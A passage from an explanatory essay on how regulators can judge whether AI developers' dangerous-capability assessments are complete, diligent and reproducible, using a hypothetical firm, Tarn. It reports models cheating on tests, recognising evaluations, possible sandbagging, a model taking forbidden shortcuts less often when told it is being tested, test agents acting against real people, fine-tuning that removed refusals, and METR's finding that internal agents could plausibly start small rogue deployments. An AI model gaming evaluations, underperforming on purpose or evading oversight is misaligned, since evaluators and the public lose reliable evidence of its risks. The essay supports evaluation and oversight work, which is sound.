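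Several companies have allowed for this reasoning. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, unlike the previous version, let the company consider its "marginal risk" relative to competitors when deciding whether to release a model. Anthropic's policy at the time said the company might lower its required safeguards if a competitor had already developed the same dangerous ability without equivalent safeguards. The Future of Life Institute reported that by mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, and that some had made a pause conditional on what competitors do.

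The relative measure is a serious consideration in deciding whether to release a model. If a dangerous ability is already available elsewhere, withholding one more model protects few people, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage. But having other sources for the ability doesn't make the danger smaller, and a developer that reports only the comparison leaves out the size of that danger, which is the figure the public most needs. A fixed baseline, such as the 2021 tools in OpenAI's biological threshold, avoids the drift.

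### Splitting the project

Questions of scope have come up in American environmental law for decades. A federal agency needs a full environmental impact statement only if a project will have significant effects, so an agency that wants to avoid one has a reason to divide the project up. It could study a 50-mile road as ten short stretches and find that none has significant effects. Courts have had to decide when two pieces of work count as one project.

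The latest Supreme Court decision on the subject concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. The Surface Transportation Board, which approves new railways, wrote a statement of more than 3,600 pages on the line's effects. It did not fully analyse the extra drilling that the railway would encourage in the basin, or the extra refining on the Gulf Coast. A Colorado county and several environmental groups sued, and an appeals court agreed that the Board should have analysed these effects more fully.

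The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). Kavanaugh accepted the Board's argument that the railway and the oil wells were "not two phases of a single action". Nobody had yet planned the wells, other companies would drill them, and the Board had no power over drilling or refining. He contrasted this with a ski resort and a housing development built next to each other at the same time, which might well be a single project. In unclear cases, he wrote, courts should accept any reasonable and "manageable" line that the agency draws. *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* (Kranz and Perls, 2025) concludes that the decision narrowed the reviews agencies must do.

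Tarn's text model and its photograph reader are one project under this test, because Tarn built both and launched them together. If an unrelated company connected the model to a laboratory robot two years later, that would be more like a separate project, as the oil wells were.

But a developer could not apply all of the railway reasoning to its own risk assessment. Terrorists and criminals are also separate actors whom it does not control, and if that were enough to exclude them, the assessment would not cover misuse. This is why Ziosi and colleagues include foreseeable misuse in the scope. Kavanaugh was also deferring to a public agency, whereas a developer assessing its own model is closer to the group of Utah counties that wanted the railway.

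### Defining the purpose

An agency must also compare a project with the reasonable alternatives, and which alternatives count as reasonable depends on what the project is for. In *Simmons v. United States Army Corps of Engineers* (1997), a federal appeals court warned that an agency could evade the law by giving a project "a purpose so slender" that no alternative would fit it.

In 1989 the city of Marion, Illinois, asked the Army Corps of Engineers for permission to dam Sugar Creek, one of the last free-flowing streams in the south of the state. The resulting lake would supply Marion and a neighbouring water district that had about 15,000 rural customers. The Corps treated the project's purpose as finding a single source for both, so it compared the dam only with other single sources. It never examined whether each could use a different source, although a pipeline from an existing lake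 ran seven miles from Marion's treatment plant, closer than the proposed lake. A judge had criticised the Corps for the same assumption in an earlier round of litigation.

Cudahy's court ruled against the Corps. It held that the general goal was to supply water to two places, and that a single reservoir was only the means Marion preferred. The court saw no reason to think two separate sources would be absurd, so the Corps had to look at that option before rejecting it. Marion insisted that two projects would cost more than one, but the judges searched the record and found no cost figures or concrete proposals. In the terms of the coverage table, the Corps had argued the alternative away without evidence.

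Cudahy accepted that the Corps was "maybe, even probably" right that a single source was best, so an assessment can be defective even if its conclusion is correct. He also presumed that the failure was inadvertent. The court could reject the assessment's scope without deciding that anyone had acted dishonestly, and an AI regulator could do the same.

Courts have disagreed about how far to trust an applicant's account of its goals. In a 1991 case about an air cargo hub in Toledo, Ohio, another federal appeals court upheld a study that examined only two options in depth, approving the airport's expansion or doing nothing. Cudahy adopted the dissenting judge's view that an agency should be sceptical of "self-serving statements from a prime beneficiary of the project". That advice suits AI regulators, because most of the documents they read will come from the developer, which is the main beneficiary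 of its own project.

Tarn could use the same trick by saying that its assessment examines "whether the text assistant enables a novice to complete a biological weapon unaided". That question would exclude photographs, expert users and partial help. A regulator following Cudahy would restate the general goal of finding out whether the product Tarn is selling could contribute to a catastrophe, and then check what Tarn had left out.

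### Exclusions that a reader can check

Developers can fairly say that no assessment covers everything. Cudahy agreed that an agency need not examine every conceivable alternative, since comparing them takes time and money. Kavanaugh complained that fear of lawsuits had led agencies to write ever longer statements. Congress capped them at 150 pages in 2023. A regulator that punished every blank row could expect AI developers to respond in a similar way, by running dozens of cursory tests of unlikely threats and so making the important findings harder to spot.

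The coverage check requires a developer either to test for a threat or to give a reason for not testing. In one of the two court cases, the railway board said that it was leaving out the effects of drilling, explained that future wells were speculative and beyond its authority, and still forecast how many there might be. In the other, the Corps never stated its assumption, and the trial court had to infer it.

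A developer may also rely on someone else's work. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of *Hoosier Environmental Council v. United States Army Corps of Engineers* (2013), a dispute over a highway through Indiana wetlands, the court held that the Corps could rely on another agency's responsible analysis but could not "rubberstamp" its assurances. Tarn's nuclear entry would pass by this standard if the government laboratory's report is as thorough as Tarn suggests.

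For example, the Canadian AI company Cohere excludes radiological and nuclear risks and self-replicating models from its framework because, it says, research on how likely they are is still immature and often lacks clear threat models. This reason seems weak, because immature research is not evidence that a risk is low, and Stelling and colleagues gave Cohere no more than 10% for justifying its exclusions. Still, the explanation is more useful to a regulator than a framework that never mentions those risks, because the regulator can ask for the studies or ask what finding would change the company's mind.

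When a developer states its reason for leaving something out, an investigator can also compare that reason with what the staff knew. If Tarn had written that it left out photographs because they made little difference, its employees' messages would have shown that to be false. Tarn didn't mention photographs, so investigators had no statement to disprove.

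## Did the tests try hard enough to find dangerous abilities?

In the coverage check, a developer earns the mark "tested" for any relevant test, even a weak one, so a regulator also has to find out how hard the testers tried. A model that succeeds at a dangerous task has the ability, but one that fails may also have it if the testers prompted it badly. A score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do. For example, the university group raised Tarn's score from 52 to 75 without changing the model.

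A developer that puts little effort into testing for dangerous abilities makes its model look safer, and it doesn't have to write anything false. For example, it can accurately report that the model scored 52 on 100 laboratory questions, even if a more careful test would have produced a higher score.

The lower bound holds only if the successes are real. Models sometimes cheat, for example by finding a file that contains the answers. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours, meaning that the model would succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person that long. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers threw out the successes that came from cheating.

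### What effort consists of

Testers make seven main choices that determine how much of a model's ability they see. Tarn's Friday employee made the weakest choice for all seven.

| Choice | The Friday test | A serious test |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Last year's wording | Wording that biologists improve after reading the failures |
| Tools | None | Web search, code, and software that helps the model keep track of long tasks |
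| Attempts | One per question | Dozens per question |
| Computing budget | A short limit on each answer | A limit that testers raise until the score stops rising |
| Expert time | Nobody opens the transcripts | Specialists spend weeks probing the model by hand |
| Further training | None | Practice on similar problems |
| Refusals | The script marks them as wrong answers | Testers use a version that does not refuse |

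Refusals can completely hide a model's ability. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) gave gpt-oss, a model OpenAI was about to release, long questions about the stages of making a biological weapon. The model scored roughly zero because it refused to answer. After they trained it to comply and to search the web for biological information, it beat the human experts' score of about 20%.

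The software around a model, called a harness, also affects test results. It controls which tools the model can use, what it remembers and whether it can retry a failed step. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better at simulated attacks on computer networks when the harness condensed earlier work, so that the model still had the relevant parts available as the task got longer. A developer's own harness can also produce weaker results than an outside tester's. When METR tested an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes with its own harness and less than an hour with OpenAI's Codex. METR suspects that OpenAI built Codex for a different style of work.

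Expert time is the easiest part of testing to cut, because a shorter session still produces a result. Before launching GPT-5, OpenAI hired 19 people with doctorates in biology to look for ways around its safeguards. In about 380 hours they reported 46 possible methods. OpenAI considered the information from only three of them practically useful for making a weapon, and it says another safeguard would have blocked those three. At that rate of one per 127 hours, a single expert working for two days would most likely have found none, and OpenAI could have truthfully reported that expert testing revealed no serious weakness.

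### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

The number of attempts is the one kind of effort with a simple formula. Suppose a model has a probability p of succeeding at a task on any one attempt. The probability that it fails k times in a row is (1 - p)^k, if the attempts are independent. So the probability of at least one success is

1 - (1 - p)^k

If a model has a 2% chance of completing a task on each attempt, the chance of at least one success is 18% in ten attempts and 87% in a hundred. A tester who tries once will almost certainly conclude that the model can't do the task, even though an attacker who runs a script overnight will probably get it to work.

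Testers can miss a dangerous ability if they make too few attempts. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a model that can use a computer, it tried the model 16 times on a simulated break-in without success. It later tried 30 times and got one success. If the true success rate was 1 in 30, the chance of failing 16 times in a row was (29/30)^16, or 58%, so the first test was more likely than not to miss the ability. Sixteen failures are weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, since even a model that succeeds 17% of the time would fail every attempt in about one in twenty 16-attempt tests.

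The formula gives the wrong answer when the attempts are not independent, most often because a score averages over different tasks. Suppose a model always solves two problems out of a hundred and never solves the rest. Its average success rate is 2%, and the formula predicts that a hundred attempts at each problem would solve about 87 of them, but the model would still solve only two. Testers therefore need to measure how the score grows with the number of attempts instead of calculating it from the average. Wallace and colleagues did this for gpt-oss on professional-level hacking puzzles. They fitted a curve to the measured scores and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of them.

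Outside the test, earlier attempts also affect the chance that later ones work. A company that notices ten failed break-ins may change its passwords, which makes the eleventh less likely to work, but an attacker who learns from each failure makes it more likely.

The attacker must also be able to recognise a success. A hacker knows at once when a break-in has worked, so 99 failures cost little. A novice with a hundred different laboratory procedures, one of them correct, may have no way to tell which it is. A regulator should therefore expect many attempts in tests of cyberattacks, and should give them somewhat less weight in biology unless the novice could check the answers cheaply. (A developer that repeats a test can also publish only the run that suits it, but that is a fault in reporting.)

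### The plateau test and the parity test

The amount of effort needed changes with each model, so a regulator can't set it in advance, but it can check whether the score was still rising when the testers stopped. To show this, the testers increase one kind of effort in steps, such as the computing budget, and plot the score at each step. If the score has levelled off, more of the same effort would probably have added little. If it is still rising, the developer has measured only what the model can do with that much effort.

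The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran such a test on simulated network attacks. OpenAI reports that AISI raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still improving at the largest budget. By contrast, METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt on software tasks and saw only modest gains after the first 5 million.

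METR's plateau suggests that the model had enough tokens, but when a score stops rising with one kind of effort, that shows little about what other kinds would do. Tarn could ask its questions a thousand times without tools, see the score level off at 52, and learn nothing about how well the model handles photographs. A score can also level off because the remaining problems are faulty. METR found seven tasks in its set that were ambiguous or assumed tools the model didn't have. Excluding them raised the model's time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes.

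The parity test compares how a developer ran its model in safety tests with how it ran the model to get the scores it advertises. Developers work hard on the scores on their launch pages because customers read them. If Tarn advertises a score on a biology exam for which the model had web search and 32 attempts per question, but its safety test allowed one attempt and no search, Tarn knew how to get more out of the model and didn't do so where a high score would have been unwelcome. This is probably the easiest check on effort, because the developer has already published half of the evidence.

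OpenAI passed one version of this test with GPT-5. According to its system card, OpenAI ran all its tests for dangerous abilities at the model's maximum "verbosity" (how much it writes), which was higher than any setting customers could choose. The 74.9% that OpenAI advertised on a well-known programming test came from the medium setting. In this respect, the safety tests got at least as much effort as the marketing, although verbosity is only a small part of the effort that goes into testing.

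Matching the effort behind advertised scores is only a minimum. An attacker may try harder than a marketing department, and if a developer advertises no biology scores, a regulator has nothing to compare. Odd results are also worth asking about. On OpenAI's simulated network attacks, for example, the small version of GPT-5 beat the full one. OpenAI thinks this is probably because the full model typically worked at shorter length. If so, its low score may partly reflect its working style rather than its ability.

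### What METR asked OpenAI to confirm

Even with the plateau and parity tests, an outside tester may miss a better technique that the developer knows about and doesn't mention. METR had three weeks to evaluate GPT-5 in 2025 and could not watch OpenAI train it, so it gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of questions about facts that only the developer could know.

The questions covered three assumptions on which METR's conclusions depended, and OpenAI published a summary of its answers.

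The first assumption was that OpenAI had not trained GPT-5 in a way that would make METR's results misleading. OpenAI answered that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities and had not put direct pressure on the model during training to hide misaligned thinking in its reasoning traces (the text it writes while working out an answer).

METR also assumed that GPT-5 was not suddenly much better than earlier models at underperforming on purpose or sabotaging research. OpenAI replied that the abilities METR had measured fitted the trend expected from the growth in computing power used for training, and that it had no particular reason to think GPT-5's reasoning traces were harder to monitor than METR supposed.

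The last assumption was that METR's results agreed with what OpenAI's own researchers had seen. OpenAI said it knew of no evidence that directly contradicted the results, and no elicitation techniques or internal tools that would drastically improve performance.

METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, significantly mislead them about its abilities, or copy itself and survive outside human control. According to the system card, METR had "much higher confidence" in these conclusions than in those of its earlier pre-release evaluations. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) attributes part of this increase to the checklist, because OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the measured abilities were not misleading. Neither document quantifies the increase.

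When METR used the checklist again that November, for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it noted that it had not verified OpenAI's answers and was assuming they were true. METR also recorded a slightly different answer about elicitation. OpenAI now said it had shared any technique it knew would drastically improve performance. This does not show whether such techniques existed, but it is more useful to a tester than the earlier answer.

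The checklist matters to a regulator mostly because it produces statements that could turn out to be false. Tarn could publish a text-only test without lying, but staff who knew about the photographs would be lying if they told a tester they knew of nothing that would drastically improve the score.

The wording leaves some room for evasion. A developer might decide that a gain of 15 points is not "drastic", or give the question to an executive who has never heard of the technique. A regulator could close some of these gaps by asking the developer to list every technique that raised a relevant score by more than a stated amount, and by requiring the people who ran the tests to sign the answer.

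### Training a model to be as dangerous as possible

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss is one of the most thorough published attempts to find the upper end of a model's abilities. The company planned to release the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, so that anyone could download and retrain it. After the release, OpenAI could not withdraw the model or add safeguards. An attacker would start by changing the model, so testing it as released would not have shown what an attacker could do with it.

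Wallace and colleagues simulated an attack by a technically skilled group that had a computing budget in the millions of dollars and could retrain a model but not build one from scratch. First they rewarded the model for complying with dangerous requests until it almost never refused. Then they trained one version for biology, using web browsing and specialist data, and another for hacking, using 264 puzzles from security competitions.

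The biology training made a large difference, partly because the model stopped refusing. Even so, the retrained model fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, and it did worse than o3, an existing OpenAI model, on all but one of the biology tests. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", its threshold for helping novices with biological weapons. The hacking training achieved little. The model had never refused the hacking tests, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. Other methods, including having the model choose the best of several next steps, added no more than four percentage points.

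The researchers also listed ways they might have fallen short. Their training dataset was small and contained no previously unknown flaws in real software. They used simple harnesses, although earlier studies had got better results by dividing work among several AI agents. They also had not restored the biological material that OpenAI had filtered out of the model's original training data. A perfunctory assessment rarely includes a list like this, because writing one requires thinking about how the tests could be better.

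OpenAI asked METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to criticise its testing method before it finished the work. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that they made 22 recommendations and that the company acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked as highly urgent. OpenAI added training data on faulty laboratory procedures, wrote a new troubleshooting test whose answers were not online, showed how scores changed with more attempts, and separated refusals from real failures.

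It also published its reasons for declining the other three urgent recommendations.

| Recommendation | OpenAI's reason for declining |
|---|---|
| Let the model make several tries and keep the best, in every test | Partial experiments suggested that full reruns would add little |
| Stop using ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in laboratory procedures, to decide whether a model is over the threshold | The test is imperfect, but dropping it would leave a major gap |
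| Compare how open and closed models refuse, and estimate what they could do in combination | Closed models rarely refuse the harmless questions that most tests use, so the comparison would reveal little |

The first reason is fairly convincing, because Wallace and colleagues published the small gains they had measured. The second deserves more scrutiny. METR (2025) notes in its account of the review that o3 had beaten the experts on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. If a model must beat experts on every test to be rated High, keeping an imperfect test that models fail makes a High rating less likely. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds in advance but did not share them, so outsiders can't tell how much the rating depended on this test. In OpenAI's favour, gpt-oss also fell short of experts on the new troubleshooting test.

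METR judged that OpenAI had implemented five of METR's six urgent recommendations and partly addressed the sixth, which asked for clear criteria for the High threshold. OpenAI would consider only suggestions that its staff could carry out within 14 business days, which excluded slower and possibly more revealing work, such as collecting a large new set of training data. Still, a regulator can learn a good deal about a developer's diligence from a list of criticisms with a reply to each, and few developers have published one.

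### What testers and regulators expect in 2026

Developers have been poor at describing how hard they tried. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared several developers' reports with a published standard for describing chemical and biological tests. All of the developers reported some items less well, including a detailed list of elicitation conditions. Without that list, a reader can't tell Tarn's Friday test from its careful one.

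OpenAI's May 2026 playbook recommends that outside testers state the model's settings and tools, the number of attempts, the time and money spent, and how they looked for cheating and refusals. It also recommends that they call a score a lower bound if it is still rising at the end of a test. A regulator could reasonably hold OpenAI's own reports to the same standard.

The EU's code of practice requires the companies that sign it to use state-of-the-art methods for drawing out a model's abilities, including suitable prompts, tools, computing and further training. They must also try to limit deliberate underperformance by the model. The testers' effort must at least match what people who might misuse the model could realistically manage, and the test setup must at least match how customers are likely to use it. Tarn's text-only test would fail this last requirement, because Tarn sells the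 model with a photograph reader.

Outside testers now get better access, but they may still not get a clear answer. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) received a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual safeguards), the model's raw reasoning, a guide to setting up OpenAI's harness, and updated answers to a questionnaire. It still could not reliably estimate the model's time horizon, because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic harness. Counting the cheating as failure gave a time horizon of about 11 hours, and counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR concluded from other test scores and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

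METR (2026) had a different problem that month with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities, because it had too few tasks that were hard enough. Developers in this position have to rely on other evidence, as Anthropic has done with a survey of its own staff. METR judged that the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, and added that a more confident assessment would take more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic. If Tarn had qualified "We judge the risk to be low" in the same way, readers would have known how little work supported it.

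### When the model recognises the test

A developer may do all of this and still publish a figure that is too low, because the model may realise it is being tested and deliberately underperform, which testers call "sandbagging".

Models now recognise tests very often. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test. The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), found that many of the properties that help people oversee AI models are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level within a few months.

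There is much less evidence that models underperform in tests than that they recognise them. OpenAI describes an experiment in which Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, led GPT-5.5 to understand that a high score might cause its developer to block its release or remove some of its knowledge. The model still answered almost every question correctly. Its reasoning showed clear signs of suspecting a test in 52% of these cases and in none of the comparison cases. Suspecting a test apparently did not lead the model to underperform, although it might lead a more capable model to do so.

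The clearest evidence that recognising a test changes a model's results concerns behaviour, not ability. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs of a task, but in 7% when an added line told it that the task was part of a test of how AI agents behave. The same line had barely affected the previous version. The experiment was a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

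*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found an error in the other direction. All six models studied behaved worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and the right purpose moved the results in the opposite direction from a wrong one. A regulator therefore can't correct for models recognizing tests by adding a fixed margin to every score.

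A low figure does not by itself show bad faith, but a regulator can examine whether the developer looked for the problem and reported what it found. METR's work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is a reasonable example. An AI monitor and METR staff checked 81 transcripts that included the model's reasoning and found no sign of deliberate underperformance. METR reported the monitor's success rate, 79% on artificial examples, and admitted that its evidence was weak. It has also suggested that further training may become necessary to bring out the abilities of more capable models.

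By contrast, suppose Tarn's staff saw in the transcripts that the model wrote that it might be being tested in half of its runs, and Tarn published the score without mentioning this. The score would be accurate, but Tarn would have left out the main reason to doubt it.

Results that show unusually little misbehavior also need some care. METR was somewhat reassured because GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly and OpenAI noticed. If future models misbehave much less, METR may worry more, because the models could have learned to avoid detection.

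### How much effort is enough

Developers can object that nobody could meet a demand for maximum effort, because there is always another prompt to try. OpenAI calls it impractical to build a special harness for every task and model. Testers who put in far more effort than any real attacker would may also report a danger that hardly exists. Wallace and colleagues note that needing 367 attempts might be feasible for someone searching public code for flaws on their own computer, but would probably deter an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on a live network.

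Realistic tests can even do harm. When AISI tested AI agents' hacking ability, it gave them internet access because a real attacker would have it, and in a few runs the agents took action against real people. AISI then paused its highest-risk hacking tests while it tightened controls on internet access and introduced live monitoring, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

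These are good reasons not to demand unlimited effort, but they don't excuse the Friday test. The threat model indicates roughly how much effort is appropriate. Tarn is worried about a novice, who could use web search, upload photographs, retry a question all evening and copy tricks from an online forum. The novice could not pay for a training run costing millions of dollars, so Tarn need not simulate one as long as it keeps the model on its own computers. If Tarn published the weights, it would need to test for more than a novice could do alone, because a skilled stranger could remove the refusals and share the result, as people have already done with other open models.

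The cost of a successful attack is often more informative than the success rate. Even at a 2% success rate, an attacker needs only about 50 attempts per success on average. If each attempt costs $3, a success costs about $150, which a criminal can easily afford. OpenAI recommends that testers report this cost where they can measure it.

The most basic steps also take little money or time. At ten cents an answer, asking Tarn's 100 questions ten times each would cost $100, and reading the transcripts of the 40 refusals would take an afternoon. A developer can cite expense as a reason for not commissioning months of specialist training, but not for failing to check whether the model had answered the questions.

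Effort should also depend on how close the model is to the threshold. If Tarn's model had scored 5 out of 100 with good tools and many attempts, another month of work would be unlikely to take it past 70, but at 52 or 65 that month could change the conclusion. OpenAI used this reasoning when it chose not to retrain gpt-oss to make it better at improving other AI systems, explaining that the model was nowhere near that threshold and that a little extra training was unlikely to get it there. A regulator can check such a reason against the scores, and ask a developer whose model was close to a threshold why it stopped when it did.

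## Can someone else reproduce the results?

A regulator that has checked an assessment's coverage and effort is still trusting the developer's figures. If Tarn reports that its model scored 52, someone else should be able to confirm the score and judge whether it supports Tarn's conclusion.

An outsider can "reproduce" a result in three ways. They can recompute the score from the developer's logs, as medical researchers sometimes reanalyse the raw data of a drug trial. They can rerun the same test on the same model, or they can test the same claim with a different method (in Tarn's case, the claim that the model would not help a novice produce a biological agent). Each way requires different materials and exposes different kinds of bad faith.

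### Recomputing, rerunning and testing another way

To recompute a score, the regulator needs the transcripts of every attempt, the scoring rules, the grade for each answer and a record of any attempts the developer left out. This is usually the check that takes the least work, because the regulator doesn't need the model. It shows whether the logs support the published figure. Reading the transcripts can also reveal careless work, such as the 40 refusals that Tarn's Friday script marked as wrong answers.

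Real tests have had the same fault. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) reports that AISI researchers analysed 6,390 transcripts and found that one model had refused about 30% of its tasks. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists two grading faults that understated models' abilities by 16% and 17%. Faults can also raise scores. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its old logs and found that some models had passed hacking tests by looking up the answers online.

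A regulator should check successes as well as failures. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes an audit of 150 runs that graders had marked as failures. The graders were wrong often enough to matter, but the audit included no successes. CAISI warns that spot checks may miss rare behaviour, and suggests using AI tools to search more transcripts. These methods are still new. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) found no standard procedure for log analysis, so they propose one in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*.

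Recomputing scores from the developer's logs works only if the logs are genuine and complete. Rerunning the tests produces new logs, so it can expose a developer that invented its logs or tested a weaker version of the model than it sells. For a rerun, the regulator needs the exact model version, prompts, tools, settings, scoring rules and number of runs. It also needs the margin of error to tell whether a difference between the original and new scores could be due to chance.

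Testing the claim by another method requires a precise statement of the claim, access to the model with the features customers will have, and experts who can design a different test. This check costs the most but is the most likely to expose a strategically narrow assessment. The table applies each check to the four versions of Tarn's assessment.

| What Tarn did | Recompute from the logs | Rerun the published test | Test the claim another way |
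|---|---|---|---|
| Tested carefully but missed a technique | 52 | About 52 | Perhaps 75, if the new testers think of splitting up the questions |
| Ran last year's script on a Friday | 52, with 40 refusals in the transcripts | About 52 | Probably higher, once the model stops refusing |
| Left out photographs on purpose | 52 | About 52 | Much higher with photographs |
| Hid a score of 81 | 81, if Tarn hands over every log | About 52 | About 81 with photographs |

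Rerunning the published test gives about 52 in every row, so a matching score is weak evidence of good faith. A higher score from another method doesn't prove bad faith, because the careful team's result would change too. The regulator would still have to find out what Tarn's staff knew.

### How many results to rerun

A long assessment may contain hundreds of results, and a regulator will rarely have time to rerun them all. A fairly small random sample is enough to catch widespread errors. Suppose 10% of the reported results are wrong. Each result drawn at random then has a 90% chance of being right, and the chance that 20 draws are all right is 0.9^20, or about 12%. So the chance of finding at least one wrong result is

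1 - 0.9^20 ≈ 88%

This treats the draws as independent, which is nearly true for a long list. The odds of catching a wrong result are slightly better for a short list. If Tarn reported 60 results and six were wrong, 20 random reruns would include at least one of the six 92% of the time.

Rarer errors take many more reruns to find.

| Share of results that are wrong | Chance that 20 reruns find one | Reruns needed for a 95% chance |
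|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 29 |
| 5% | 64% | 59 |
| 2% | 33% | 149 |
| 1% | 18% | 299 |

Even if all 20 reruns match, the rest of the assessment could contain many errors. If 14% of the results were wrong, a regulator would still draw 20 correct ones about one time in twenty. These figures also hold only if rerunning a wrong result always reveals the error. If random variation hides half of the errors, the 88% chance of finding at least one falls to 64%.

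Random sampling is a poor way to find a single falsified result that changes the conclusion. If Tarn had falsified only its biology score out of 200 results, a random sample of 20 would have a one in ten chance of including it. The regulator should therefore rerun every result on which the conclusion depends, especially any close to a threshold, and sample from the others.

The regulator must choose the sample itself. If Tarn chose it and knew which 10% of its results were wrong, it could offer 20 of the others, and the chance of finding an error would drop from 88% to zero. Even an honest developer might offer its tidiest tests. The regulator should draw the sample from a list of every test the developer ran, and only after the developer has handed over its results. If the sample were drawn earlier, Tarn could take extra care with the tests it expected the regulator to check.

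A wrong result may be an honest mistake, even when every error makes the model look safer. Broken tools, unnoticed refusals and overly strict graders all lower scores in these tests, so a careless but honest team would also tend to make its model look safer. Eight errors in that direction are therefore weaker evidence of bad faith than they would be if each error were equally likely to raise or lower the score, in which case all eight would lower it only once in 256 times.

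### What outsiders can check from published reports

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for what developers should publish about their chemical and biological tests. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups, which cover the threat a test is relevant to, how testers built and graded the test, how they elicited the model's ability, how the model performed, how people performed, and how the developer interpreted the results. A report gets one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies.

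Several of the criteria cover information that would help someone else rerun the tests. A report should state the exact model version, the safeguards in place during the test, the number of questions and runs, and the margin of error. It should also include a sample question and answer, with dangerous details removed if necessary.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of spring 2025. Of the 23 criteria the researchers counted, 16 were partly met by at least one report and eight were fully met by at least one. But the reports were much weaker on any individual test. For their best-documented tests, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind 5 of 19. The reports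 left out details of elicitation and gave no sample questions, so an outsider could not have rerun the tests from the reports alone. All three reports came out before the standard existed, and the researchers thought reporting was improving.

More recent figures cover AI testing in general. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and checked whether each came with a few basic settings, such as the maximum length of an answer and the "temperature", which controls how random the model's choice of words is. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and measure. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same model and test, the outsiders supplied 17% of these settings on average and the developers supplied none.

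Reuel and colleagues also found that, for 98.2% of model-test pairs, only one party had reported a result. Several organisations had reported the same measure in 181 cases, and their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of them. Some of those gaps may be due to chance, since the 5% cut-off ignores random variation. The missing settings are less of a problem for a regulator than for the public, because a developer may have kept them and could hand them over.

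### METR's assessment of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using AI agents internally. It is an example of testing by another method, because METR did its own assessment instead of repeating the companies' tests. METR considered whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission.

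Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw reasoning. The companies also shared unpublished information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast AI was progressing. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them very hard to shut down. It expected the agents' ability to do so to increase substantially within months.

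METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which unpublished information METR could reveal. METR then wrote the public report, which did not need the companies' approval. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. Under some earlier arrangements, METR had needed a company's approval to publish.

The companies still had considerable influence. Any of them could have left without public notice before approving the release of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and dropped out. Companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR mentioned this only where it thought the redaction was highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledges that it needs good relationships with the companies. It was fairly reluctant to contest redactions,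 left out some unflattering claims that were hard to defend and not very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

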